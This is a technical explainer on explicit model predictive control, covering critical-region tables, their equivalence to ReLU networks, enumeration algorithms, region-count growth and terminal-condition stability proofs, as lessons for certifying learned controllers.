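# Lessons from explicit model predictive control for certifying learned controllers

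## What is explicit model predictive control, and what does it mean to certify a controller?

In explicit model predictive control, an engineer solves an optimisation problem in advance for every condition a machine might be in and stores the answers in a table. The machine's controller then looks up the next action instead of computing it. Control engineers developed the method around 2000 for machines that were too fast, or had processors too small, to run an optimiser. Because the table is finite, people can also inspect it and prove things about it. Neural networks now do some of the same work, and reading through a network's weights reveals very little. But one very common kind of network computes the same kind of function as these tables, so the methods of proof may carry over.

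All such proofs address the same difficulty, which is that a controller has to act well in infinitely many situations and tests can cover only finitely many. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn a satellite to a commanded orientation, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). On 30 October 2025 they tested it on a real 4.2-kilogram satellite called InnoCube. The network brought all three axes to within one degree of the target in 114 seconds and kept them there for the next 276 seconds. This is good evidence that the network can turn this satellite from that starting orientation. The result is encouraging for other orientations and spin rates, but it proves nothing about them. The team also used a monitor called the Safety Cage, which switches the network off at once if, for instance, the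 satellite spins faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis.

More tests narrow the gap but do not close it. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, explain that simulated runs explore the set of reachable states from the inside, so a campaign that finds no violation still certifies nothing about the states between the runs. A network trained to serve as a proof has the same problem. It can meet the required conditions at every sampled point and violate them elsewhere, as Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hyperlyve*. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) calls the lack of guarantees about the controlled system a significant obstacle to using neural controllers where safety is critical.

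### Model predictive control

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers that describes its present condition, such as its position and velocity. The input $u$ is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor's torque. A controller is a function that assigns an input to every state, and a model is a rule that gives the state $x^+$ one time step later from the present state and input. Using the controller's output as the model's input gives the closed loop, in which the plant and controller act on each other over time. Constraints are limits on the input or the state, such as a motor's maximum torque or the corridor that a spacecraft must stay within on approach.

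Model predictive control (MPC) chooses inputs by planning. At each step, the controller takes the measured state, predicts how the plant would respond to various sequences of future inputs, and picks the lowest-cost sequence that respects the constraints. It applies only the first input, then measures the state again at the next step and makes a new plan over a horizon shifted forward by one step. *On the Synthesis of Piecewise Affine Control Laws* (Bemporad, Heemels and Lazar, 2010) also calls the method receding horizon control because of this shift.

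In the standard version the model is linear and the cost quadratic. With a horizon of $N$ steps, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k\right) + x_N^\top P x_N$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k,\qquad x_k \in \mathcal{X},\qquad u_k \in \mathcal{U},\qquad x_N \in \mathcal{X}_N .$$

The target is the origin, $x = 0$. The matrix $Q$ penalizes distance from the origin, $R$ penalizes control effort, and $P$ penalizes the distance of the plan's final state from the origin. The sets $\mathcal{X}$, $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{X}_N$ are polyhedra, which are sets described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as an interval on a line, a polygon in the plane or a box in space.

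The model fixes every predicted state once the inputs are known, so the states drop out by substitution. What remains is a quadratic program in the stacked inputs $z$:

$$\min_z \; \tfrac12 z^\top H z + x^\top F^\top z \quad\text{subject to}\quad G z \le W + S x .$$

The measured state $x$ now appears only as a parameter, and only linearly. Online MPC solves this program at every step using the measured value of $x$, while explicit MPC solves it once with $x$ left as a symbol.

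### A controller solved by hand

The smallest interesting case has one state, one input and a horizon of one step. Let the plant be $x^+ = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, and let the cost be

$$x^2 + u^2 + (x+u)^2 .$$

The cost penalizes both the next state's distance from zero and the control effort. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $4u + 2x$, and the remaining step is to find which constraints hold with equality at the optimum. These constraints form the active set.

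Suppose neither limit is active. Then the derivative must vanish, which gives $u = -x/2$, and this respects $|u| \le 1$ only when $|x| \le 2$. Suppose instead that $u = -1$. For this to be the best choice, the cost must not fall as $u$ moves up from $-1$, so the derivative there, $2x - 4$, has to be at least zero, and that means $x \ge 2$. By symmetry $u = +1$ is optimal when $x \le -2$. The last combination, both limits active at once, is impossible. The complete controller is therefore a table with three rows:

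| State | Active limit | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x < -2$ | $u \le 1$ | $u = +1$ | $x + 1$ |
| $-2 \le x \le 2$ | none | $u = -x/2$ | $x/2$ |
| $x > 2$ | $u \ge -1$ | $u = -1$ | $x - 1$ |

Each row covers a critical region, the set of states that share one optimal active set and so one formula. *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Jones and Kvasnica, works through a similar problem in one dimension, where the four combinations give three intervals and a single point. With more constraints there are far more combinations to try, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints (*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, 2026).

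The form of the answer is general. Whenever the matrix $H$ is positive definite, which a strictly positive price on effort ensures, the optimal input is a continuous piecewise-affine function of the state. That is, there are finitely many polyhedra $\Omega_i$ that together cover the states for which the problem has a solution, and

$$u(x) = F_i x + f_i \quad \text{if } x \in \Omega_i .$$

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Bemporad and colleagues call an explicit model predictive controller "essentially a lookup table of linear feedback gains". The machine only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate that region's formula.

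### The same function as a neural network

A ReLU network is a neural network built from units that compute $\max(0, w^\top x + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are set by training. On one side of a boundary, a unit is off and outputs zero. On the other side, it is on and its output is affine in its input. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every operation is affine, so the whole network is affine too. The inputs that produce a given pattern form an activation region, and a network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous piecewise-affine function.

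The hand-solved controller shows how close the relation is. Two ReLU units reproduce the table exactly:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{x}{2} + 1\right) + \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{x}{2} - 1\right).$$

When $x$ is below $-2$, both units are off and the output is $1$. Between $-2$ and $2$, only the first unit is on and the output is $-x/2$. Above $2$, both units are on, their slopes cancel, and the output is $-1$. The network's activation regions are the same as the table's critical regions.

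Engineers train a network rather than write down such a formula, so its regions depend on its data and on the course of its training, whether it learns by imitating an existing controller or by reinforcement learning. The boundary at $x = 2$ in the table marks where the actuator reaches its limit, but a boundary inside a trained network usually has no meaning that anyone could state. Some networks are not piecewise-affine at all. The one on InnoCube uses a smooth activation function called SiLU, so it has no affine regions to list.

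### Why engineers wanted tables

Researchers invented the tables to make MPC easier to run, not to support proofs. Bemporad and others presented *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* in 2000 to bring MPC to small systems with fast sampling, where solving a quadratic program at every step took too much computation. A 2004 survey, *Explicit approaches to constrained model predictive control*, gives the motive as high sampling frequencies together with high reliability and low software complexity.

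The gain in speed can be large. Jones and Kvasnica describe a controller that keeps a multi-core processor from overheating by deciding how fast each core runs. The table took 196 seconds to compute in advance and fills 71 kilobytes. Evaluating it takes 10,737 arithmetic operations, while CPLEX, a commercial solver, needs about 4.1 million on the same problem. On a machine that does 70 billion operations a second, they put the times at 145 nanoseconds for the table and about 59 microseconds for CPLEX. The hardware can also be cheap. Bemporad and colleagues cite a custom chip of about 20,000 logic gates that evaluates an explicit MPC law in roughly a microsecond. They caution that whether a table beats an online solver depends on the processor time, data memory and program memory available.

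An iterative solver takes a varying number of steps, and in a bad case it can overrun the sampling period. It is also a large piece of numerical software with its own failure modes, all of which somebody must examine before it flies. Silva and Silvestre give both reasons for preferring a table in spacecraft that close in on a target in orbit. Their controller plans 51 steps ahead, occupies 10.5 megabytes, and needs under 300 nanoseconds per evaluation. They say the table would fit in the memory of a flight computer for CubeSats, which are small standardised satellites such as InnoCube.

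### What "certified" can mean

People use the word "certification" for at least three different things, and much confusion about learned controllers comes from sliding between them.

One kind of proof concerns the control function alone. For the hand-solved table, the input never exceeds 1 in size, which can be checked directly because two rows are constants and the middle row, $-x/2$, reaches its extremes at the ends of its interval. This check covers every real number $x$ and requires no simulation or reference to the plant. A proof that bounds how far a network's output can differ from a trusted controller's is also of this kind.

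Another is a proof about the closed loop under a model, which needs different tools. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. In the example, the interval from $-2$ to $2$ is invariant, because halving a number in it gives a number between $-1$ and $1$. A critical region is not always invariant. Silva and Silvestre point out that the closed loop can leave the region where no constraint is active, so they compute an invariant set within that region.

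Invariance keeps the state from escaping but does not bring it to the target. To show that the state converges to the target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a function $V$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step of the closed loop, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. In the example, $V(x) = |x|$ works because each step halves it inside the middle region and lowers it by exactly 1 outside. Every starting state therefore converges to zero, so the region of attraction (the set of starting states from which this happens) is the whole line. $V$ is a certificate, which means that someone else can check it without knowing how it was found.

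A failed certificate, however, is only weak evidence that something is wrong with the system. Yarbrough and colleagues show a candidate Lyapunov function, a ReLU network with eight units, for a two-dimensional system whose trajectories do converge. The candidate divides the domain into sixteen regions and violates the Lyapunov conditions in ten of them, so it needs more training.

A controller can pass one of these two kinds of proof and fail the other. If the plant instead triples its state at every step, $x^+ = 3x + u$, with the same cost and the same limit on $u$, the quantity to minimize is $x^2 + u^2 + (3x+u)^2$. The same calculation gives $u = -3x/2$ for $|x| \le 2/3$, $u = -1$ for $x > 2/3$, and $u = +1$ for $x < -2/3$. This three-region table is correct, since each entry is optimal for the stated problem and the input respects its limit in every state. But in the middle region the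 next state is $3x - 3x/2 = 1.5x$, and the state also grows in the outer regions, so the closed loop diverges from every starting point except zero. This happens because the controller minimizes the cost over only one step, and over one step, letting the state grow a little gives a lower cost than using the larger input needed to stop it.

So optimal inputs do not guarantee that a closed loop under MPC is stable. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary constrained linear MPC problem and always decide correctly whether its closed loop is globally stable. This holds even with a horizon of one step and all weights equal to the identity, the form of cost used in the two examples here. He built MPC problems whose closed loops reproduce systems of the form $x^+ = \mathrm{sat}(Ax)$, where "sat" clips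 each coordinate to the range from $-1$ to $1$; global stability was already known to be undecidable for those systems. The stability of a particular controller can still be settled, as $|x|$ settles it for the first example. Because there is no universal test, engineers either design stability in from the start, using theorems that impose their own conditions, or search for a certificate case by case.

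A certificate also depends on the model it assumes. Silva and Silvestre prove their result for every starting state in a given set and every sequence of disturbances within a given bound, which no simulation campaign could do. But the proof assumes linear equations for the relative motion of two spacecraft. Over one sampling period, those equations are off by 0.31 metres when the chaser starts 2 kilometres from its target, and by 115 metres when it starts 100 kilometres away. They therefore limit the method to the close-range phase with a target on a nearly circular orbit. If the real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, the theorem no longer applies to the spacecraft.

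The remaining sense of certification is approval by an authority, such as an aviation regulator that permits an aircraft to fly. The authority judges the whole product and the evidence behind it, which may include a mathematical proof, under rules that vary by industry. In research paper titles, "certified" and "certifiable" nearly always refer to proofs, and a reader who takes them to mean approval will think learned controllers are much closer to being put into service than they are.

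### Three practices to carry over

Around their tables, control engineers built up three working practices, each of which has an obvious counterpart for learned controllers.

Region enumeration means listing every region and the formula that holds in it. The hand-solved controller has three regions, and its two-unit network gives the same three. Enumeration is useful because it breaks a claim about infinitely many states into finitely many claims about affine functions, which are much easier to check. Yarbrough and colleagues already do this with trained ReLU networks, listing the activation regions and testing the Lyapunov conditions in each one.

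Stability certificates are the Lyapunov functions and invariant sets just described. Some use the list of regions. Others rely on how the designer set up the optimisation problem, and these carry over less easily to neural networks, because a network trained by reinforcement learning is not derived from such a problem.

Complexity limits are bounds on a controller's memory use and running time that are known before it runs. The hand-solved table needs eight stored numbers (two boundaries, three slopes and three constants) and at most two comparisons, one multiplication and one addition per step. For an ordinary feedforward network, the operation count is just as easy to state, because the same layers run in the same order whatever the input. But a modest network may have millions of activation regions, so enumerating them can take a great deal of computation even if running the controller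 takes little.

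## How is the table of regions computed, and how fast does it grow?

The one-step controller solved by hand above had two constraints, so trying every combination of them took only a few lines. A controller of useful size has dozens, and each additional constraint doubles the number of combinations. Turning a given active set into a formula and a region takes only linear algebra. Searching for the active sets that actually occur is much harder, and if there are too many of them, the table can't be built.

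### From an active set to a formula and a region

The problem to solve is again

$$\min_z \; \tfrac12 z^\top H z + x^\top F^\top z \quad\text{subject to}\quad G z \le W + S x ,$$

where $z$ stacks the planned inputs and $x$ is the measured state. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions characterise its optimum. They attach to each constraint $i$ a number $\lambda_i$, its multiplier, which measures how fast the optimal cost would fall if someone loosened that constraint. When $H$ is positive definite, a plan $z$ is optimal exactly when some $\lambda$ satisfies

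$$Hz + Fx + G^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad Gz \le W + Sx, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(G_i z - W_i - S_i x) = 0 \;\text{ for every } i .$$

The product in the last condition is zero only if the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero. Choosing one of these cases for every constraint amounts to picking an active set $\mathcal{A}$. This choice is the only hard part, since the remaining conditions are linear once it is made.

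Let $G_\mathcal{A}$, $W_\mathcal{A}$ and $S_\mathcal{A}$ be the rows that belong to $\mathcal{A}$. All other multipliers are zero, so the first condition gives $z = -H^{-1}(Fx + G_\mathcal{A}^\top \lambda_\mathcal{A})$. Substituting this into the equality $G_\mathcal{A} z = W_\mathcal{A} + S_\mathcal{A} x$ and solving for the multipliers gives

$$\lambda_\mathcal{A}(x) = -\left(G_\mathcal{A} H^{-1} G_\mathcal{A}^\top\right)^{-1}\left(W_\mathcal{A} + (S_\mathcal{A} + G_\mathcal{A} H^{-1} F)\,x\right),$$

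$$z(x) = -H^{-1}\left(Fx + G_\mathcal{A}^\top \lambda_\mathcal{A}(x)\right).$$

Both are affine in $x$. The conditions not used so far are that the active multipliers are nonnegative and that the plan respects the inactive constraints:

$$\lambda_\mathcal{A}(x) \ge 0, \qquad G_i\, z(x) \le W_i + S_i x \;\text{ for every } i \notin \mathcal{A}.$$

These inequalities are linear in $x$, so they describe a polyhedron, which is the critical region. Strictly, the polyhedron also includes the region's boundary, but this causes no problem because neighbouring formulas agree there.

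Extending the hand-solved controller to a horizon of two steps shows the formulas at work. The plant is still $x^+ = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, and the cost now adds up the squares of both inputs and of all three states. That gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the only active constraint is $u_0 \ge -1$. The formulas then give the multiplier $\lambda = 3x - 5$ and the plan $u_0 = -1$, $u_1 = -(x-1)/2$. The multiplier is nonnegative when $x \ge 5/3$, and $u_1$ stays above $-1$ when $x \le 3$, so this active set owns the interval from $5/3$ to $3$. The other active sets work the same way:

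| State | Active limits | $u_0$ | $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-5/3 \le x \le 5/3$ | none | $-0.6x$ | $-0.2x$ |
| $5/3 \le x \le 3$ | $u_0 \ge -1$ | $-1$ | $-(x-1)/2$ |
| $x \ge 3$ | $u_0 \ge -1$ and $u_1 \ge -1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

The last two rows have mirror images for negative states, so the table has five regions.

### Nine regions, and three to the power N

In their 2000 paper on explicit MPC, Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos worked through a plant with two states and one input constrained to lie between $-2$ and $2$. With a horizon of two steps, the plan contains two inputs and four inequalities, which have $2^4 = 16$ subsets. Seven of these are impossible because an input cannot equal both $-2$ and $2$. Each planned input is at its lower bound, at its upper bound, or between them, which gives $3^2 = 9$ combinations. All nine occur, and the table has nine regions.

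In one of the nine regions, no constraint is active, and the first input is a linear function of the state. In two others, only the second planned input is at a limit, and the first input is a linear function of the state plus a constant. In the remaining six, the first input is at $2$ or $-2$. The machine applies only the first input, so the nine regions contain five different control formulas.

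The one-state example also has two planned inputs with three options each, but only five of its nine combinations occur because it has only one state. When the constraints limit only the inputs, the state enters the problem only through the vector $Fx$. With one state, $Fx$ can only move along a line, which misses four of the nine cells. A second state lets it reach every point of the plane, and therefore every cell. A plant described by one number never needs a hard push in one direction followed by a hard push in the other, but a plant with a position and a velocity may well need to accelerate and then brake.

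When Bemporad and his coauthors added a limit on the state, the number of regions rose from nine to eleven. A single extra inequality doubles the number of subsets of constraints, from 16 to 32, so nearly all the new subsets added no region.

For one input with two bounds and a horizon of $N$, the same argument allows up to $3^N$ regions. That is 243 for five steps, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Having several inputs multiplies the exponent by their number, and limits on the states add to it. Borrelli (2003), in *Constrained Optimal Control of Linear and Hybrid Systems*, gives a bound of $2^m$ for $m$ inequalities of any kind.

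### Finding the active sets

The critical regions fit together without gaps, so practical methods start from one region and move outward to neighboring regions. Testing all $2^m$ subsets with the formulas above would take too long unless $m$ is small.

Geometric methods solve the quadratic program at one state, identify the active set, compute its region and then explore outward from there. Borrelli describes several ways to explore. The original method of Bemporad and his coauthors divides the rest of the space by reversing the region's inequalities one at a time, then repeats the procedure in each piece. These cuts can split other critical regions, so the algorithm has to recognise the fragments afterwards. Baotić's method takes a small step across the centre of each facet (a flat side of the polyhedron) and solves the quadratic program again there.

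Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad found a shortcut for computing the regions. In the ordinary case, the active sets of neighbouring regions differ by exactly one constraint, which can be identified from the facet between them. A constraint leaves the active set if its multiplier falls to zero at the facet, and an inactive constraint joins if it becomes tight there. In the two-step example, the multiplier $3x - 5$ reaches zero at $x = 5/3$, so the region on the other side has no active limits.

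All of these methods depend on facets, but computing points on facets is numerically unreliable, increasingly so as the number of states grows (Arnström and Axehill, 2024, *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver*). Finding the facets also requires removing redundant inequalities, which takes much of the computing time. The most efficient geometric methods also assume that regions meet along whole facets, which is not always true. Finally, a step across a facet can skip a very thin region. When Tøndel and Johansen (2002) plotted the regions for a simple two-state plant in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, most of them were very small.

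For anyone who wants to certify the controller, finding every region matters more than speed. A missed region leaves some states without an entry in the table, and a proof that checks the listed regions one by one does not cover those states.

Degeneracy is a further complication. The formula for the multipliers needs the inverse of $G_\mathcal{A} H^{-1} G_\mathcal{A}^\top$, which exists only if the rows of $G_\mathcal{A}$ are linearly independent. This condition can fail, as in one of Borrelli's examples, where the task is to choose three nonnegative numbers that add up to 1 and satisfy $z_1 + 3z_2 + 5z_3 = x$, at the lowest quadratic cost. For $x$ between 2 and 3 the best choice has $z_3 = 0$, and for $x$ between 3 and 5 it has $z_1 = 0$. At exactly $x = 3$ both are zero, so four equations hold for three unknowns and their rows cannot be independent. The two intervals are neighbours, but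 moving between them swaps one active constraint for another, so the rule of a single change fails.

Borrelli skips such a set when its region is only a shared boundary. Otherwise, he keeps an arbitrary independent subset of its constraints and relies on the rest of the search to find the other combinations.

### The connected-graph algorithm

Combinatorial methods search among the active sets themselves and leave the geometry alone. In the early ones the program arranged all subsets in a tree and cut off a branch as soon as its root proved impossible. Arnström and Axehill instead call two active sets adjacent if one of them has exactly one constraint more than the other, and search along these links:

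1. Solve the quadratic program at one state and put its active set on a list.
2. Take a set off the list. If its rows are independent, compute its multipliers, plan and region from the formulas.
3. Check whether the region contains any state. If it does, record the set, and add to the list every untried set with one constraint more or one fewer.
4. If the rows are dependent, add only the untried sets with one constraint fewer.
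5. Stop when the list is empty.

In Borrelli's example, the search starts from the set with $z_3 = 0$ and adds $z_1 = 0$. The rows are now dependent, so the search tries removing constraints, and dropping $z_3 = 0$ leads to the neighbouring region. Arnström and Axehill prove that such a chain links any two active sets that have independent rows and non-empty regions, even in degenerate problems, so the algorithm finds all of these sets. The proof applies to exact arithmetic, but the algorithm still removes one source of holes, because correctness no longer depends on stepping across a facet in the right place.

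The chain sometimes has to pass through a region with no volume, such as the single point $x = 3$. An earlier combinatorial method, by Ahmadi-Moshkenani, Johansen and Olaru, handled degeneracy by detecting constraints that are active with a zero multiplier, which required solving an auxiliary problem with $1 + p + 2m$ variables for $p$ parameters and $m$ constraints. Arnström and Axehill only need to check whether a region is empty, which they do by looking for its point closest to the origin, a problem with $p$ variables. For six states and ten constraints, their problem has 6 variables and the earlier one has 27.

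They tested a program based on the algorithm on 100 benchmark problems, against the established packages MPT, which uses a geometric method, and POP, which uses an older connected-graph method that still relies on facets. Each solver had at most 100 seconds per problem. The new program was about a hundred times faster than either package. The comparison looks fair, since they tried several internal solvers for both MPT and POP and kept the fastest. However, the benchmark came with POP, and it provides little evidence about problems too large for all three programs.

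The work now depends mainly on the number of regions and much less on the number of subsets. Each recorded set leads to at most $m$ new candidates, so a problem with 437 regions and 60 inequalities needs roughly 26,000 tests, plus some extra for degenerate sets, even though it has about $10^{18}$ subsets. But any search takes at least as long as writing down the full table of regions, which may be very large.

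### How many regions occur in practice

Tøndel and Johansen solved the 437-region problem. Its plant is a double integrator, like a mass on a frictionless track, with limits on force and speed. As they increased the horizon one step at a time from 1 to 15, the number of regions grew from 5 to 437. If force and speed could each be at a lower limit, at an upper limit or in between at every step, there would be $9^{15}$ combinations, around 200 trillion. Doubling the horizon from 7 to 14 multiplied the count by about four, from 95 to 379, so the observed growth was not exponential.

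Other problems fall between this example and the upper limit. In *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025) computed a table of 63 regions for a controller of a randomly generated plant with six states, one input and a horizon of five. Tøndel and Johansen also computed tables for a laboratory helicopter with six states and two inputs.

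| Problem | States | Planned inputs | Low/free/high combinations | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from 2000, horizon 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Schaller and colleagues, horizon 5 | 6 | 5 | 243 | 63 |
| Helicopter, horizon 1 (Tøndel and Johansen) | 6 | 2 | 81 | 33 |
| Helicopter, horizon 3 (Tøndel and Johansen) | 6 | 6 | 531,441 | 2,528 |
| Double integrator, horizon 15 (Tøndel and Johansen) | 2 | 15 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 437 |

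The number of regions can nearly reach the exponential bound. Schaller and colleagues also tabulated a small investment problem that divides money among seven stocks, with the seven expected returns as parameters. Each stock is either in the portfolio or not, which gives 128 combinations, and all of them have a region except the portfolio with no stocks. The other 127 could all occur because the problem has as many parameters as constraints.

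The number of constraints that can become active sets the exponent in the growth of the region count. The MATLAB documentation page *Explicit MPC*, from MathWorks, lists the number of inequalities that could be active at the solution as the main factor. A speed limit that the plant never approaches adds no regions.

The horizon matters because every extra step adds its own copy of the constraints. *On the structure of the set of active sets* (Mönnigmann, 2018) shows that every active set for horizon $N+1$ consists of a choice of active constraints for the new first step followed by an active set for horizon $N$. A program can therefore build the list of active sets one stage at a time, although the regions may change shape or vanish. The paper also shows that a region stays the same as the horizon grows if its plans end strictly inside a zone around the target where no limit will matter again.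 This helps explain why the number of regions so often falls short of $3^N$. In the one-state example, each extra step adds only two regions, for a total of $2N + 1$.

The number of regions depends much more on how many inputs the optimiser can choose freely than on how far it looks ahead. Tøndel and Johansen separated the two by input blocking, which holds the planned input constant over stretches of the horizon. With a 15-step horizon and four free values, the double integrator needed 41 regions instead of 437, and the input was off by 0.0024 on average and 0.09 at worst, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. Cutting the horizon to four steps instead gave 35 regions and a worst error of 0.23. For the helicopter, a 50-step horizon with three free parameters took 3,464 regions, not many more than the full three-step problem, and gave clearly better control in simulation. With blocking, however, the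 table describes a slightly different controller, and any proof of stability has to be about that controller.

**The state dimension** affects how many of the possible combinations the states can reach, as in the step from five regions to nine above, but it does not appear in $2^m$ itself. The number of regions grows in proportion to the horizon in the one-state example and roughly with its square in the double integrator. This suggests that each further state raises the power by one, though two examples are not enough to establish that. In practice, more states usually also mean more limits, and so a larger exponent. Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, describe the task as exponential in both the system dimension and the horizon.

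Even with all three fixed, the number of regions is hard to predict. In *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger varied only the weight on control effort in a problem with two states and one input. The table had 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending on the weight. Retuning a controller late in a project may therefore make its table too large to fit in memory.

### What sizes are practical now

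Building a table is now routine for small problems. Schaller and colleagues combined Arnström and Axehill's solver with CVXPYgen, a program that translates an optimisation problem written in Python into C code. The user describes the problem in a few lines and changes one option to get an explicit solver instead of an iterative one. Generating the code for the six-state controller took 9.1 seconds, and the compiled program occupies 93 kilobytes. A power-management problem with only five regions took 8.7 seconds, so most of the 9.1 seconds is evidently overhead.

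The solver accepts up to 1,024 inequalities. With one bounded input and no other limits, that would allow a horizon of 512 steps, but the number of regions will normally limit the horizon long before that. The program stops with a warning if the table exceeds a set size. Schaller and colleagues recommend explicit solvers only for relatively small problems. MathWorks similarly advises including only essential constraints, keeping the control horizon short or using blocking, and avoiding constraints on the plant's outputs.

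Beyond that, success depends on the particular problem. *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (Xu, Lou and colleagues, 2021) reports 2,271 regions for an inverted pendulum on a cart, with four states and a horizon of ten. For a plant with ten states and the same horizon, MPT ran out of memory, while a combinatorial method listed every optimal active set in about 73 seconds. The paper's own method avoids enumeration by sampling states and piecing together the affine formulas found there, which works because many regions share a formula. At a horizon of 20 it took 229 seconds, but there was no exact table to compare the result with. Xu, Lou and colleagues checked it on five million random points, which supports a statement about probability but not about every state, so the method loses the main advantage of a table for certification.

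Faster algorithms have thus raised the practical limit on table size but not removed it. Tables with a few thousand regions are now practical, which typically means a handful of states and free inputs. Larger plants are also feasible if few of their constraints ever become active. For general problems, however, *Neural Compression of Long ADMM Trajectory for Multiparametric Quadratic Program* (2026) still cites exponential growth in the number of regions as the reason exact tables do not scale, and proposes replacing them with a neural network.

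## What does the stability proof of a tabulated controller rest on?

A table can hold the right formula for every region and still drive the plant away from its target, as happened with the plant that triples its state at every step. The proof of stability therefore usually rests on how an engineer sets up the optimisation problem. With a suitable cost and constraint at the end of the horizon, a short general argument proves that the closed loop converges. This argument applies to the function from states to inputs, whether a processor evaluates it by solving a quadratic program or by looking up a row. An exact table is the same function as the online controller, so the proof covers it too, without a check of each region.

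Engineers can also test the closed loop region by region, regardless of how the table was produced. This takes far more computation and can fail to prove stability even when the loop is stable, but it applies to any piecewise-affine controller.

### Conditions at the end of the horizon

To prevent a failure like the tripling plant's, engineers require every plan to end in a state from which some simple controller could bring the plant to its target. They also assign that state a terminal cost at least as large as the cost that controller would incur from there.

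Write $\ell(x,u) = x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ for the cost of one step, with $Q$ and $R$ positive definite, and $V_f(x) = x^\top P x$ for the terminal cost. The terminal set $\mathcal{X}_N$ has to lie within the state limits and contain a neighbourhood of the target. For every $x$ in it there must also be a permitted input $u$ with

$$Ax + Bu \in \mathcal{X}_N, \qquad V_f(Ax+Bu) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,u).$$

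The first condition means that a simple controller can keep the state in the terminal set. The second means that, under this controller, the terminal cost falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. Adding this up over all future steps shows that $V_f(x)$ is at least the total cost of running the simple controller forever. The simple controller only has to exist, and the machine never has to run it. *Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) surveyed the many versions of these conditions proposed by then.

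For a linear plant, the usual simple controller is the linear law $u = Kx$ that would be optimal without limits, and $V_f$ is the total cost of following it. The terminal set is the largest set in which this law satisfies every limit forever. That set is usually a polyhedron, so the problem is still a quadratic program with a table, but each face of the polyhedron adds an inequality and may add regions to the table. If the plant is stable and only the input is limited, the simple controller can be $u = 0$ and the terminal set can be the whole space, which adds no constraint.

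The tripling plant, $x^+ = 3x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, shows the remedy at work. Take $u = -3x$ as the simple controller. It brings the state to zero in one step and respects the input limit when $|x| \le 1/3$. That step costs $x^2 + 9x^2 = 10x^2$ and later steps cost nothing, so a terminal weight of 10 satisfies the inequality exactly. The one-step problem becomes

$$\min_u \; x^2 + u^2 + 10(3x+u)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |u| \le 1,\; |3x+u| \le \tfrac13,$$

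and its solution again has three regions:

| State | Input | Next state | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-4/9 \le x \le -11/30$ | $+1$ | $3x+1$ | $x^2 + 1 + 10(3x+1)^2$ |
| $-11/30 \le x \le 11/30$ | $-30x/11$ | $3x/11$ | $101x^2/11$ |
| $11/30 \le x \le 4/9$ | $-1$ | $3x-1$ | $x^2 + 1 + 10(3x-1)^2$ |

The state now shrinks in every region, but the table has no entry for states beyond $4/9$, because no permitted input brings them to the terminal set in one step. A horizon of two steps extends the range to $13/27$, and longer horizons bring it closer to $1/2$. No controller can extend it further, because at $1/2$ even the full input only holds the state where it is.

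### The shifted plan

Suppose that the optimal plan at state $x$ consists of the inputs $u_0^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*$ and leads through the states $x_1^*, \dots, x_N^*$, the last of which lies in the terminal set. The machine applies $u_0^*$ and arrives at $x_1^*$. A plan for this new state is already at hand. It keeps the unused inputs and appends the input $u_f$ that the simple controller would choose at $x_N^*$:

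$$\left(u_1^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*, u_f\right).$$

This plan respects every constraint because its first $N-1$ inputs come from a valid plan, and the terminal conditions ensure that $u_f$ is permitted and keeps the state in the terminal set. The optimisation problem therefore has a solution at the new state and, by the same argument, at every later one. This property is called recursive feasibility. For a table, it means that a state with an entry never leads to a state without one.

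The same plan shows that the cost falls. Let $V(x)$ be the optimal cost at $x$. The shifted plan saves the cost of the step just taken and adds one new step at the end, so it costs

$$V(x) - \ell(x,u_0^*) + \Big[\ell(x_N^*,u_f) + V_f(Ax_N^*+Bu_f) - V_f(x_N^*)\Big].$$

By the terminal conditions, the bracket is at most zero. The optimal plan at the new state costs no more than the shifted one, and therefore

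$$V(x_1^*) \le V(x) - \ell(x,u_0^*).$$

$\ell$ is positive away from the target, so $V$ falls at every step and is a Lyapunov function. The region of attraction includes every state for which the problem has a solution.

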